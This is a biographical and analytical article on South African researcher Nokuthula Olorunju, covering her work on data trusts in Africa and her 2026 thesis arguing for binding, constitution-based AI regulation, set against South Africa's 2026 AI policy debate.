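# Nokuthula Olorunju: career, publications and views on data and AI regulation in Africa

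## Education, research posts and collaborators

Nokuthula Olorunju is a South African attorney and researcher who writes on data governance, human rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of her public argument is in two works. She wrote a 2022 paper with the researcher Rachel Adams on whether data trusts (legal arrangements in which people pool their data under trustees who must act in their interest) suit African societies. In her 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Cape Town (UCT), she argues for binding AI rules based on South Africa's Constitution.

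South Africa's general data protection law is the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013, or POPIA. It sets conditions that organisations must meet when they collect, store or share information about someone. For example, they must have a specific purpose, keep the information secure, and let people see and correct it. An independent body, the Information Regulator, enforces the Act. Most of its provisions took effect only in July 2020, and organisations then had a year to comply.

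Data justice is broader than data protection because it considers how fairly data governance distributes benefits, harms and power, as well as whether it protects privacy. Suppose a company collects crop records from small farmers with their consent, keeps the records safe, and then sells forecasts based on them at a price the farmers can't afford. POPIA might not prohibit this, but supporters of data justice would still object because the farmers supplied the data and got nothing back.

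### Legal training and research posts

Olorunju holds an LLB, the degree South African lawyers need to practise, and an LLM, a master's in law, from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. According to Research ICT Africa, a think tank that studies digital policy in Africa, Olorunju's focus was cyberlaw, or information and communication technology law. Olorunju also has certificates in practice management and compliance, and qualified as an attorney, a South African lawyer who deals directly with clients.

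Olorunju's first research post on record was as a research assistant and PhD intern in the Developmental, Capable and Ethical State unit of the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), South Africa's public research agency for the social sciences.

Olorunju then took up a doctoral research fellowship at HUMA, the University of Cape Town's humanities institute. The university's staff page, *Nokuthula Olorunju*, gives the focus as "4IR and Ethics of Care in Africa" and names the Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, alongside HUMA. "4IR" stands for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a popular term in South African policy for the spread of AI, robotics and connected devices. The ethics of care is a school of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another and the responsibilities this creates, rather than from general rules or adding up consequences.

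The dates of these posts are uncertain because neither institution dates its biography. Both biographies were written before Olorunju finished the doctorate. Research ICT Africa describes the HSRC post in the past tense, so that post came earlier. It is less clear whether Olorunju joined Research ICT Africa during or after the HUMA fellowship.

Both biographies list the same research interests: AI, data privacy, the courts, gender equality, land rights, civil society and public interest litigation (court cases that people bring to settle a question for a whole group). Most of these concern courts and rights, which may help explain why the thesis treats AI as a constitutional problem even though the degree is in commercial law.

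### The doctorate and the present post

ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (3 September 2026) gives the degree as a PhD in Law (Commercial Law) and the main title of the thesis as *Artificial intelligence, bias and the rule of law*. UCT was due to confer the degree on 8 September. ITWeb and IT-Online, which also reported on the thesis, both called Olorunju a "graduand", someone who has met the requirements for a degree but has not yet received it. Their reports came out in the week before the ceremony, so they can't confirm that it went ahead, though there is little reason to doubt it.

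On 7 September 2026, TechCentral, a South African technology news site, described Olorunju as a research fellow at the think tank Research ICT Africa. This is the most recent dated reference to Olorunju's job, and it is consistent with the think tank's own biography, which gives no title. Nothing suggests that Olorunju has changed jobs since then.

### The Global Center on AI Governance

Some descriptions of Olorunju name a different employer, the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation led by Adams. It works on AI policy in Africa and other parts of the world that have little say over the technology, and says it began in early 2024. No public record of Olorunju holding a post there has been found.

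The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) counts a team of 13 and refers readers to the organisation's website for the full staff list. It also lists sixteen analysis pieces and policy briefs from March 2025 to February 2026. Olorunju is not named as an author of any of them, though three entries shorten their author lists to "et al". This alone is weak evidence that she was not working there, since many people work for a research organisation without getting a byline in a given year. It is stronger when combined with a news report from the same year that names a different employer for her.

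The association most likely comes from the people Olorunju has worked with. Adams and Olorunju both worked at the HSRC and Research ICT Africa and co-wrote the data trusts paper, and Adams later co-founded the Center. Mark Gaffley, another co-author, also went to the Center, as did Leah Junck, a former HUMA fellow who is now its head of research. Someone who looked up Olorunju's collaborators would repeatedly find the Center's name and could easily assume that Olorunju had moved there too. This is an inference from who worked where, and nobody seems to have documented the mistake itself.

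The institutions have kept close ties, which makes the mix-up even easier. The Global Center on AI Governance reports that it wrote questions on AI for the HSRC's yearly survey of social attitudes, which interviewed 3,095 South Africans. It also runs short courses with UCT and the University of the Witwatersrand, and it set up a research hub on AI safety, peace and security with UCT's AI Initiative. Gaffley and Junck are honorary lecturers at UCT, and Gaffley is also a visiting research fellow at the University of the Witwatersrand.

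Of these collaborators, Rachel Adams is the most prominent in AI policy. A profile on the site of AI4D, a programme that funds AI research in developing countries, describes her as a lead drafter of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and an adviser to UNESCO and the UN. She also wrote *The New Empire of AI* (2025), a book on global inequality. In January 2026 the University of Cambridge appointed her research professor and executive director at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

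### Joint and single-author publications

Olorunju co-wrote the book *Human Rights and the Fourth Industrial Revolution in South Africa*, which the HSRC's press published in 2021, before the data trusts paper. It grew out of a South African Human Rights Commission workshop in March 2020. The Commission is one of the independent watchdogs that the Constitution creates, and in a later thesis Olorunju returned to the role such bodies could play in overseeing AI. The book has nine authors, so none of its arguments should be attributed to Olorunju alone.

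It is unclear how much other work Olorunju has produced. Research ICT Africa says Olorunju has written several articles and chapters, some co-authored, and taken part in conferences, but it names none of them. The University of Cape Town mentions only co-authored articles.

The thesis is therefore the first long work to set out Olorunju's views without co-authors. A short public version followed on 20 November 2026 as an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper. In *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation*, Olorunju (2026) argued against waiting any longer to regulate.

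## Whether data trusts can work in Africa

The idea of a data trust came out of a mostly Western debate about how people could have more say over what companies do with their data. In *African data trusts*, Olorunju and Adams (2022) concluded that trusts adapted to African values and history could be useful, but that African countries should not simply copy trusts designed elsewhere.

*Information & Communications Technology Law* published a later version, with the same title and authors, online in September 2023 and in volume 33, issue 1, in 2024. In the new abstract, Olorunju and Adams dropped the warning about a "straight import" and added that discussion should start from the differences between communities. The footnotes cite nothing after July 2022, so the evidence is probably much the same as in the first version.

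### How a data trust works

In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds something valuable and must manage it for someone else's benefit, as when a relative looks after a child's inheritance. In a data trust, people pool their data, or their rights over it, and the trustee manages the pool for them.

The best-known design is in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. Members pool the rights that data protection law already gives them, such as the right to make a company delete their records. The data can stay where it is. A trust of this kind can only be as strong as its members' rights under local law.

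Suppose a group of small farmers set up a trust before a company starts selling forecasts based on their crop records. They agree on written terms, for example that any company using the records must sell its forecasts to members at cost. The trustee then negotiates with the company for all of them and can refuse access or withdraw it later. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* proposes a trust for British patients' records that would involve similar decisions. Committees might approve researchers and set access fees, charging companies more.

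The trustee has a fiduciary duty, a legally enforceable duty to act in the members' best interests. This is stricter than an ordinary duty of care, which only requires reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. Trustees can take a salary, but they can't profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. Delacroix and Lawrence compare a company that promises to be a fiduciary for its own users to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. They therefore want trustees independent of the companies that collect the data.

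A member who thinks the trustee has broken this duty can go to court. The trustee must then show that they acted loyally and prudently, and the court can enforce the trust. Members can also leave for another trust if they can move their data.

A data trust differs from individual consent, where each person deals with a company alone and usually has to accept its terms or go without the service. It also differs from state ownership, because nobody has to own the data and the trustee answers to members who chose to join. *Data trusts to support participatory data governance in South Africa?*, a May 2022 post by Research ICT Africa, describes a draft government policy that would have made data generated in South Africa the country's property. The government withdrew the draft for more work after heavy criticism.

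### The case against copying the model

In the same post, Research ICT Africa discussed the problems a South African data trust would face. It is unclear who wrote the post. It refers to the 2021 human rights book as "our book" and defines a data trust in nearly the same words as Olorunju and Adams, so they may well have contributed to it. Without a confirmed byline, though, it is safest to credit the post's figures to the think tank.

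The argument starts from the premise that a fiduciary duty protects members only if they can and will go to court to enforce it. At least 16 million South Africans, over a quarter of the population, live under customary law, the community-based rules and procedures that the Constitution recognises alongside statute and common law. Research ICT Africa noted that people in these systems handle disputes through traditional, community-led processes. Someone who would normally take a grievance to a traditional leader may be unlikely to sue a data trustee.

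However, this figure measures which legal system people live under, not what they would do about a dispute over data. People under customary law can still use the ordinary courts, and nearly three-quarters of South Africans don't live under it. A trust could also write a local way of settling disputes into its terms, though that might help some members more than others, since Research ICT Africa itself described many customary structures as patriarchal. So the premise is a serious problem for a trust in a rural village but much less of one for a trust of ride-hailing drivers in Johannesburg.

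Regulators can't easily fill the gap, because many African data protection authorities are short of money and staff. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026), a study of data licences for disability groups, cites Olorunju and Adams as finding that communities rely on customary processes because these authorities are under-resourced. The Research ICT Africa post, however, presents these as separate problems, so a bigger budget for the regulator might not change where people take their disputes.

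Members also have to know when something has gone wrong. Research ICT Africa said a key finding of the 2021 book was that many South Africans are unaware of their digital and data rights. It added that women and men differ in their access to digital tools and their understanding of these rights. A trust could therefore widen the gap between those who understand the data and those who don't.

Delacroix and Lawrence would reply that this is why people need trustees. Very few people anywhere have the time or knowledge to keep track of their data, so it makes sense to appoint someone who does. The same disagreement came up at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference, in *Data Stewardship, an alternative governance framework for Data Justice* (2022), a session that Research ICT Africa helped run. An audience member objected that it was pointless to discuss stewardship before educating the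 population. A presenter answered that people use computers without knowing how the processor works, and asked whether communities should have to understand every governance model.

The presenter had a point about the technical details, but members still need to know enough to complain. Putting the burden of proof on the trustee only helps once somebody has brought a case.

A third problem is that POPIA, South Africa's data protection law, may not give data trusts a clear legal basis. Legal scholars disagree about whether it allows broad consent, where someone agrees to uses of their data that haven't been specified yet. A data trust would probably need something like broad consent, because the trustee has to decide on requests that come up after members have joined. If POPIA requires consent to a specific purpose, the trustee might have to ask every member for consent to every new request.

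Research ICT Africa also wrote, incorrectly, that no data protection law in Africa gave people a right to data portability, which means obtaining their data from one organisation and moving it to another. Section 38 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people that right. POPIA doesn't, so the point still holds for South Africa.

The legal gap also exists outside Africa. The European Union's data protection law gives people rights to portability and erasure, but Choksi and colleagues report that people can't currently transfer those rights to a trustee. South Africa's Parliament could resolve much of the uncertainty by amending POPIA, which makes this the easiest of the problems to fix, at least in principle.

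### Whether a trust could make exploitation worse

Together, these problems could leave a trustee in charge of a lot of data with nobody checking what they do with it. Research ICT Africa warned that AI and data companies might then get vulnerable people's data more easily, especially if trusts were exempt from the stricter consent rules. It compared this to colonial rulers who claimed to be trustees of local people and their land while exploiting both, often with legal backing.

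Some of the mistrust is more recent. *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (2021) describes African researchers' worries about "parachute research", in which researchers from richer countries take African data home and publish from it while ignoring local scholars. Pollicy, in *Exploring the future of data governance in Africa* (2021), traced part of the popularity of data trusts to Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that proposed "civic data trusts" for urban data in Toronto in 2018. In the Global Solutions Initiative's *Reclaiming data trusts*, Sean McDonald warned that large, well-financed interests were shaping the debate because they wanted as much data sharing as possible.

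Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different terms, so that competition protects people from bad trustees. Some trusts might give data freely to medical research, others might look for the best price, and people could switch if they were unhappy or changed their minds. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI collectively, similarly argues that a choice of trusts gives people a collective say that they don't get by consenting to a platform's terms individually.

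But Delacroix and Lawrence say this only works if new trusts are easy to set up, the data is secure, and a person's data can be both moved and erased. South African law gives people no general right to move their data. Members also have no reason to leave if they don't know that a trustee has behaved badly. Competition would therefore help least in the communities that Research ICT Africa was most worried about.

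A better reply to the exploitation argument is that companies already collect this data without a trustee, so even a weak trust might be an improvement. Data trusts had little track record when Olorunju and Adams were writing. According to the Global Partnership on AI's interim report *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), 80% of the projects it surveyed were less than five years old or not yet running. The premises give good reasons not to copy the model unchanged, but they don't establish that a trust would leave people worse off than they are now.

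### Ubuntu, collective rights and the CARE principles

Olorunju and Adams also argued that African traditions already offer ways of thinking about collective decisions, and that data governance on the continent should build on them whether or not it uses a formal trust.

One source is Ubuntu, a southern African ethical idea that a person is a person through relations with others. If people are connected in this way, it makes little sense to leave decisions about data entirely to individuals. Another is the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a treaty that gives rights to peoples as well as individuals and sets out individuals' duties to their families and societies. Most data protection law is instead about one person's rights against one organisation.

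Olorunju and Adams also used the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) matches these to fairly concrete rules. It links "authority to control" to a right to notification, for example, and three of the four principles to the rights to see, correct or delete personal data. But these are mostly individual rights. To apply the principles collectively, a trust would also need rules about who speaks for the community and how to share the benefits.

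A data trustee guided by Ubuntu would also need written terms, because the principle may be too vague to guide law by itself. It could be used to justify sharing clinic records for the good of the community, or refusing them to a researcher who has no relationship with the patients. In 1995, several members of South Africa's Constitutional Court drew on Ubuntu in *S v Makwanyane*, the case that abolished the death penalty, but they used it to help interpret written rights such as life and dignity.

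Mishra and Kugler (2024) came to a related conclusion when they considered whether community values could be a basis for Africa's continental rules on digital trade. They argued that countries need to identify their collective needs and settle them in the agreement. Similarly, the founders of a data trust might conclude from ubuntu that the trustee should consult the community, but they would still have to decide how often, with whom, and what happens when people disagree.

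There is some evidence that people hold these values. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) surveyed 157 people who had grown up across 25 African countries. Respondents often said that their communities had shaped their values, and they put more weight on communal relations than on individual freedoms. However, all had a professional or educational interest in AI and 90% had degrees, so their answers are a poor guide to what people in rural areas think.

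Amugongo and colleagues also describe an African relational account of trust in which people don't need to be certain of a trustee's abilities, only to believe that the trustee will act in their best interest and try to meet their expectations. This is close to the idea behind a fiduciary duty, but also uncomfortably close to the blind trust that Research ICT Africa warned about.

Ubuntu is a southern African idea, so it can't represent the whole continent. Olorunju and Adams emphasise heterogeneity in the journal version of their paper, which partly answers this concern.

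Their recommendations cover participation, women's empowerment and capacity-building. Participation means involving people in decisions about their data, and Research ICT Africa extended this to people affected by the use of data, even if they supplied none. Capacity-building includes digital education and access, which the think tank considered a precondition for data trusts. The recommendation on women is useful because relying on tradition could tie data trusts to customary structures that men dominate. Research ICT Africa suggested that new data communities could form outside those structures, around women's rights in a particular area.

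### What stokvels can and can't teach

Olorunju and Adams used a case study of stokvels in their 2022 paper to make collective decision-making more concrete. Stokvels are South African savings clubs whose members pay into a shared pool and take turns drawing from it. Research ICT Africa reported that they had over 11 million members and almost R50 billion in savings, or about R4,500 per member. The think tank traced the practice to apartheid, when people who weren't white had no access to formal banks.

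Suppose ten women each pay R500 a month into a stokvel, and each month a different woman takes home the R5,000. After ten months, everyone has taken out as much as she put in, but each has had a lump sum that would otherwise have taken her up to ten months to save.

Pooled data can work in a similar way. One farmer's crop records are worth very little to a forecasting company, but a whole district's records may be worth a lot, and the farmers can bargain over them together. Stokvels are also relevant to the argument about courts, because millions of people trust them with their money even though they remain largely informal. This suggests that a group can make and keep rules about a shared resource without relying much on lawyers, at least when it is small and its members know one another.

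The comparison with a stokvel fails when something goes wrong. If the treasurer steals the R5,000, the woman whose turn it is will notice that month, but members of a data trust may never find out that a trustee has secretly passed on their data, because they still have their own copies. Getting the data back is also much harder, because the company can keep copying it. A member can leave a stokvel with her money, but leaving a data trust doesn't undo what others have already learned from her records.

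Members' data also affects people who never joined the trust. If one of the ten women shares her genetic data, she may reveal that her sister is at risk of a disease. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) uses this kind of case to argue that people need collective ways to govern data. Such cases are also a problem for data trusts, because the trustee's duty is to the members. A trustee could fulfil that duty by selling their data at a good price and still harm their relatives.

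In its research note *Embodied data and just AI*, Research ICT Africa rejected the idea that data about people is simply a resource, because using it affects their bodies and lives. Stokvels, which pool money, are therefore a better model for how members might decide together than for how a trustee should treat the data.

### Alternatives in practice

Some African projects share the aims of data trusts without using their legal form. At the 2022 Internet Governance Forum session, Kristophina Shilongo of Research ICT Africa described Abalobi, a platform founded in 2015 that helps small-scale fishers record and sell their catches. The fishers can use the data to bargain with government departments or to show that they depend on waters where a company wants to drill. The platform uses pictures to explain consent, and a non-profit board governs how it shares the data. It also records work that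 often goes unnoticed, such as women packing fish. The example suggests that people can benefit from pooling data without understanding data law, provided they can see how it helps them.

Pollicy's *Collective Data Protection* proposed a broader version of this kind of bargaining, in which African states would help people with similar interests negotiate as a group with online services. People could then bargain collectively, as in a data trust, without necessarily putting their data under a trustee.

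A different approach is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, a set of standard terms for sharing African datasets. Ordinary open licences treat a student in Lagos and a large American company the same. CIPIT, in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, explains that this one lets users in developing countries use the data for free, as long as they share any modified dataset on similar terms. Users elsewhere must pay royalties or provide some other benefit to the dataset's owners. A "split sheet" lets contributors agree at the start on how much each put in. The licence was still being tested in the real world when CIPIT described it. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing inequitable openness in licences for sharing African data and datasets*, present it as a model that other regions could copy.

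The licence deals more directly with payment than a general promise of loyalty does. But it gives control to whoever provides the dataset, not necessarily to the people the data describes, and no trustee owes those people a duty. Enforcement is also difficult. Choksi and colleagues found that disability groups who wrote their own licence terms still worried about how to monitor and enforce them. A dataset owner in Nairobi would likewise have trouble finding out that a foreign company had used the data without paying, and then raising the money to sue.

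## The case for regulating AI through South Africa's Constitution

Enforcement, a weak point of data trusts and open licences, is central to Olorunju's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence, Bias and the Rule of Law* (2026). She argues that voluntary principles and scattered statutes don't protect South Africans well enough from AI, and that the state should enact binding rules based on the Constitution.

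The full text doesn't appear to be online yet. The public sources for its argument are Olorunju's Mail & Guardian article and a few press reports, which drew on a university statement and a profile that UCT News published on 2 September 2026. These sources cover the main steps and the recommendations but very little of the legal reasoning that connects them.

### The argument of the thesis

According to IT-Online, Olorunju combined theoretical, doctrinal and comparative methods. Doctrinal research involves working out what the law is from statutes and judgments, and comparative research involves studying how other countries handle the same problem. The theoretical part was a constitutional framework for assessing the different approaches. These methods can find gaps in the law but not measure how often AI systems harm people because of them.

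The argument starts with bias. AI systems learn patterns from past records, so they can repeat any discrimination those records contain. Apartheid laws used race to decide where South Africans could live and which jobs they could do, and records of pay, addresses and loans still reflect this. Olorunju is particularly worried about racial and gender bias in lending and employment. She also lists risks that have less to do with bias, such as deepfakes, mass surveillance, cybercrime and copyright infringement.

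She is also concerned about AI systems that haven't been trained on South African data. The justice minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi, gave a similar warning at a University of Johannesburg conference in July, saying that most AI learns from North American and Asian datasets and lacks South Africa's historical context (SAnews, *Kubayi addresses AI and the Law conference*, 2026). But more local data won't always reduce bias. It would probably improve a translation tool that handles isiZulu badly, but more South African loan records might simply teach a lender's system more of apartheid's legacy.

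Olorunju then argues that self-regulation, where companies set their own rules and no court or regulator enforces them, can't deal with these risks. She accepts that it has filled some gaps, as have ethical principles. But neither has the force of law, and companies can choose the principles that most easily fit what they already do. For example, a lender could promise to keep customers' data secure, which it already has to do, and make no commitment about who gets a loan.

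Existing law does have legal force, but Olorunju finds it disjointed. She wrote in the Mail & Guardian that South Africa isn't short of laws but lacks "uniformity and coherence". Several bodies claim authority over the same area, their mandates conflict, and it is unclear who authorises what. Each regulator can assume that another is responsible for a problem, which can leave gaps that she expects people to exploit.

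*The architecture of trust* (2026), a sponsored article by the South African law firm ENS, calls the country's framework for AI accountability "fragmented, not failing" and urges company boards to strengthen their oversight. A fair test of the framework is whether someone harmed by an AI system can get a remedy.

The last step in the argument is that the Constitution is South Africa's supreme law, so any rules on AI must respect and protect the rights in it. This is true, but it doesn't show that the state has to pass new rules, since existing statutes and any policy the government adopts are also subject to the Constitution.

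Section 7(2) of the Constitution could fill this gap, because it obliges the state to "respect, protect, promote and fulfil" people's rights. The press reports don't mention whether Olorunju relies on it. In *Glenister v President of the Republic of South Africa* (2011), the Constitutional Court used this duty to hold that the state must have an independent anti-corruption body, but the majority let the state choose among reasonable ways of doing so. A court might similarly decide that the state must respond to harm from AI, but not require any particular framework. The thesis is therefore more convincing as advice to Parliament than as an account of what the Constitution already requires.

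### What Olorunju proposes

Olorunju describes the constitutional approach as a hybrid framework. The state would clarify each institution's responsibilities, set up an interdisciplinary AI oversight body, and avoid creating duplicate structures. Experts from several fields would inform the legislation and help implement it.

Existing institutions would handle part of the regulation if they had the resources and clear mandates. Asked which constitutional institutions could play a role, Olorunju told UCT, "Honestly, all of them." These include the Human Rights Commission, the Commission for Gender Equality and the Public Protector, which investigates misconduct in government. Sector regulators would also take part. The medicines regulator, for example, might oversee software that helps doctors diagnose patients.

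Involving all these bodies and adding a new one is somewhat at odds with reducing overlap. This would be manageable if the new body mainly coordinated the others, for example by deciding which of them should handle a complaint. If it also investigated and fined companies, its work would overlap with the Information Regulator's whenever an AI system used personal data. It is unclear from the press reports which kind of body Olorunju wants.

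Organisations that develop or use AI would have to show that they comply with human-rights standards. They would also be accountable throughout a system's lifecycle. According to TechCentral, this should mean more than an annual "tick-box" exercise. A system that passes its tests at launch can become unfair later, after an update or when an organisation uses it on a different group of people.

The proposal would give the public clearer rules, assessments of AI systems and a way to complain about misuse. Olorunju also wants information about AI in all 12 official languages, which have included South African Sign Language since 2023. This information is important because a complaints process is of little use to people who don't know that an AI system made a decision about them.

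Olorunju doesn't think there is a perfect way to regulate AI, and advises countries to start with what they can realistically implement. She thinks South Africa should learn from international practice without adopting American or European rules wholesale. She and Adams reached a similar conclusion about data trusts.

Olorunju told UCT News that South Africa's "wait-and-see" approach had let it benefit from watching how other countries regulate AI, but that waiting too long could lead it to adopt "copy-and-paste" laws that don't fit. By November she was firmer, writing in the Mail & Guardian that the grace period had run out and that more people would suffer exploitation and rights violations the longer the country waited.

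### An illustration: a biased credit score

In a hypothetical example not taken from the thesis, a bank trains a credit-scoring system on 20 years of its own loan records. The bank leaves out race but includes home addresses, which partly reveal race because apartheid laws segregated neighbourhoods. A Black woman in Soweto and a white man in a formerly white suburb have the same income and repayment history. He scores 640 and she scores 580. The cut-off is 600, so the system automatically refuses her.

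Section 9 of the Constitution, the equality clause, prohibits unfair discrimination by private organisations as well as the state. It covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral mostly disadvantages one group. In *City Council of Pretoria v Walker* (1998), the Constitutional Court held that treating residents differently according to where they lived was indirect racial discrimination, because apartheid had divided those areas by race. The applicant therefore wouldn't have to prove that the bank meant to discriminate.

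She would normally bring her case under the Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act of 2000, which puts the equality clause into practice. If she can produce enough initial evidence of discrimination, the bank must prove that it didn't discriminate or that it did so fairly. An equality court can award damages, order the bank to stop, or order an audit of its practices. The National Credit Act of 2005 also prohibits unfair discrimination by lenders, direct or indirect, and entitles her to a written statement of the main reason for the refusal.

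Section 71 of POPIA, the data protection law, also generally prohibits decisions that seriously affect someone if they rest solely on automated profiling, explicitly including profiling of creditworthiness. There is an exception for contracts such as loans, but a bank that refuses someone must still let her respond to the decision and tell her enough about the system's logic to do so. If an employee reviews each refusal, the rule may not apply, because the decision is no longer solely automated.

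So South African law already covers much of this case. ITLawCo's *AI regulation in South Africa* makes the same general point, listing POPIA and equality legislation among the laws that govern AI. An article on the legal website The Legal Quorum is more critical, calling POPIA's framework "woefully inadequate" for algorithmic bias and opaque decisions. That may be a fair criticism of POPIA alone, but equality legislation deals more directly with discrimination.

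The applicant's main difficulty is getting evidence. The bank might tell her that it refused her mainly because of her area's history of missed payments, but she wouldn't learn that it refuses 40% of Black applicants and only 20% of white applicants with similar repayment records. Without those figures, she may not have enough evidence to make the bank defend itself. She might also be unsure whether to approach the Information Regulator, the National Credit Regulator, the Human Rights Commission or an equality court.

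Under Olorunju's proposal, the bank would have to show that its system met human-rights standards before and after it went into use. This would probably mean comparing refusal rates by race. The applicant would have a clearer way to complain, and the body handling her complaint could ask for the results.

The bank would need data on race to run this test. POPIA places extra restrictions on such data but allows organisations to use it to comply with laws that protect people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. A clear legal duty to test for bias would therefore help a bank that wanted to check its system but worried about breaking POPIA.

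Even then, a court might still have to decide whether the difference was unfair. The bank could argue that addresses help predict who will repay, and the applicant could reply that using them only passes on the effects of segregation. The proposal would do more to reveal the evidence than to settle that argument.

### Government policy in 2026

The government was working on its own AI policy when Olorunju's thesis became public, and the work had gone badly. Cabinet approved a draft for public comment, and the communications department published it on 10 April 2026. News24, a South African news site, then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft didn't exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the failure had damaged the draft's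 "integrity and credibility".

The withdrawal became official on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), which attributes the false references to AI hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) reports Malatsi's later, fuller account of how the mistake happened.

Malatsi appointed an independent panel chaired by Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, to produce a replacement. TechCentral describes the new version as deliberately light-touch. It would set national guidelines and leave each sector to write its own strategy. TechCentral notes that the delay has kept South Africa off a World Bank list of more than 80 countries with published AI strategies.

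The redraft is due before cabinet by March 2027, months later than promised. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the drafting team was working towards a deadline of 30 November. The public can comment only after cabinet approves the redraft. In late November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft. Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that MPs were also considering a dedicated AI Act.

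TechCentral notes that Olorunju doesn't address the department's work, but says her conclusions "run against its grain". That assessment could change once the government publishes the redraft. Even a stricter policy wouldn't be enough for Olorunju, because Parliament would still have to pass a law to create legal duties for companies.

### The case for a lighter touch

Supporters of lighter regulation can point out that South Africa's existing laws are broad enough to cover new technology. The Artmey's *AI regulation on the horizon*, a law firm's guide, explains that the Cybercrimes Act applies to hacking, identity theft and deepfake crimes committed with AI, and that the Consumer Protection Act can cover AI in marketing and automated decisions. An AI law has to define AI and may soon be out of date, while a general ban on fraud covers new tools without an update.

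In *Regulating AI*, an opinion article for TechCentral, de Vos (2026) argued that South Africa doesn't need new AI laws, only the evidence to apply existing ones when something goes wrong. The credit example supports the point about evidence, but it also suggests a counterargument. A bank has little reason to collect figures that could help an applicant sue it, so it may do so only if the law requires it. A narrow duty to test systems and keep the results would make existing law easier to use, and would also be a binding AI rule of the kind Olorunju wants.

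Another concern is that regulation could hold back innovation. An opinion article on Magzter, a digital newsstand, warned that writing a dedicated AI law now could "strangle" the technology through overregulation. It responded in part to the legal writers Snail Ka Mtuze and Morige, who, like Olorunju, use the Constitution to argue for AI legislation. The cost of compliance is a real problem for small companies, since a start-up with five employees probably can't afford compliance staff the way a large bank can.

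Olorunju accepts that regulation shouldn't unnecessarily discourage innovation or investment, and wants a framework that can change as AI does. She could also answer that regulators' conflicting mandates are expensive for companies, which have to work out which regulator to satisfy. Parliament could reduce the burden further by requiring proof of compliance only for systems that make important decisions about, for example, loans, jobs or welfare benefits.

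The argument that the state lacks the capacity to enforce new rules is harder to answer. A department that published a policy with invented sources may struggle to find people qualified to audit a bank's credit model. Olorunju herself lists weak implementation among the causes of AI misuse, and another statute wouldn't fix that. Most of POPIA, for example, took effect seven years after Parliament passed it.

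Olorunju's advice to start with what is feasible helps here. Regulators could agree on who handles which complaints without hiring many people, and a duty to test would put much of the cost on companies. But someone would still have to check the tests, or they could become the tick-box exercise she wants to avoid. A first stage limited to these measures would be much closer to the light-touch approach than the phrase "constitutional framework" suggests.

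The two sides are closest on sector expertise. A medical scanner and a credit-scoring system fail in different ways, so it makes sense for health and financial regulators to write the detailed rules. Olorunju would keep these regulators involved, and the redraft would let sectors write their own strategies. The two sides differ on whether every sector must meet the same binding minimum. Without one, a bank, an insurer and an employer that turned down the same person could each have to meet a different standard for explaining the decision. This is a good reason to set a few common duties on testing, explanations and complaints, but a weaker reason to create a large new regulator.
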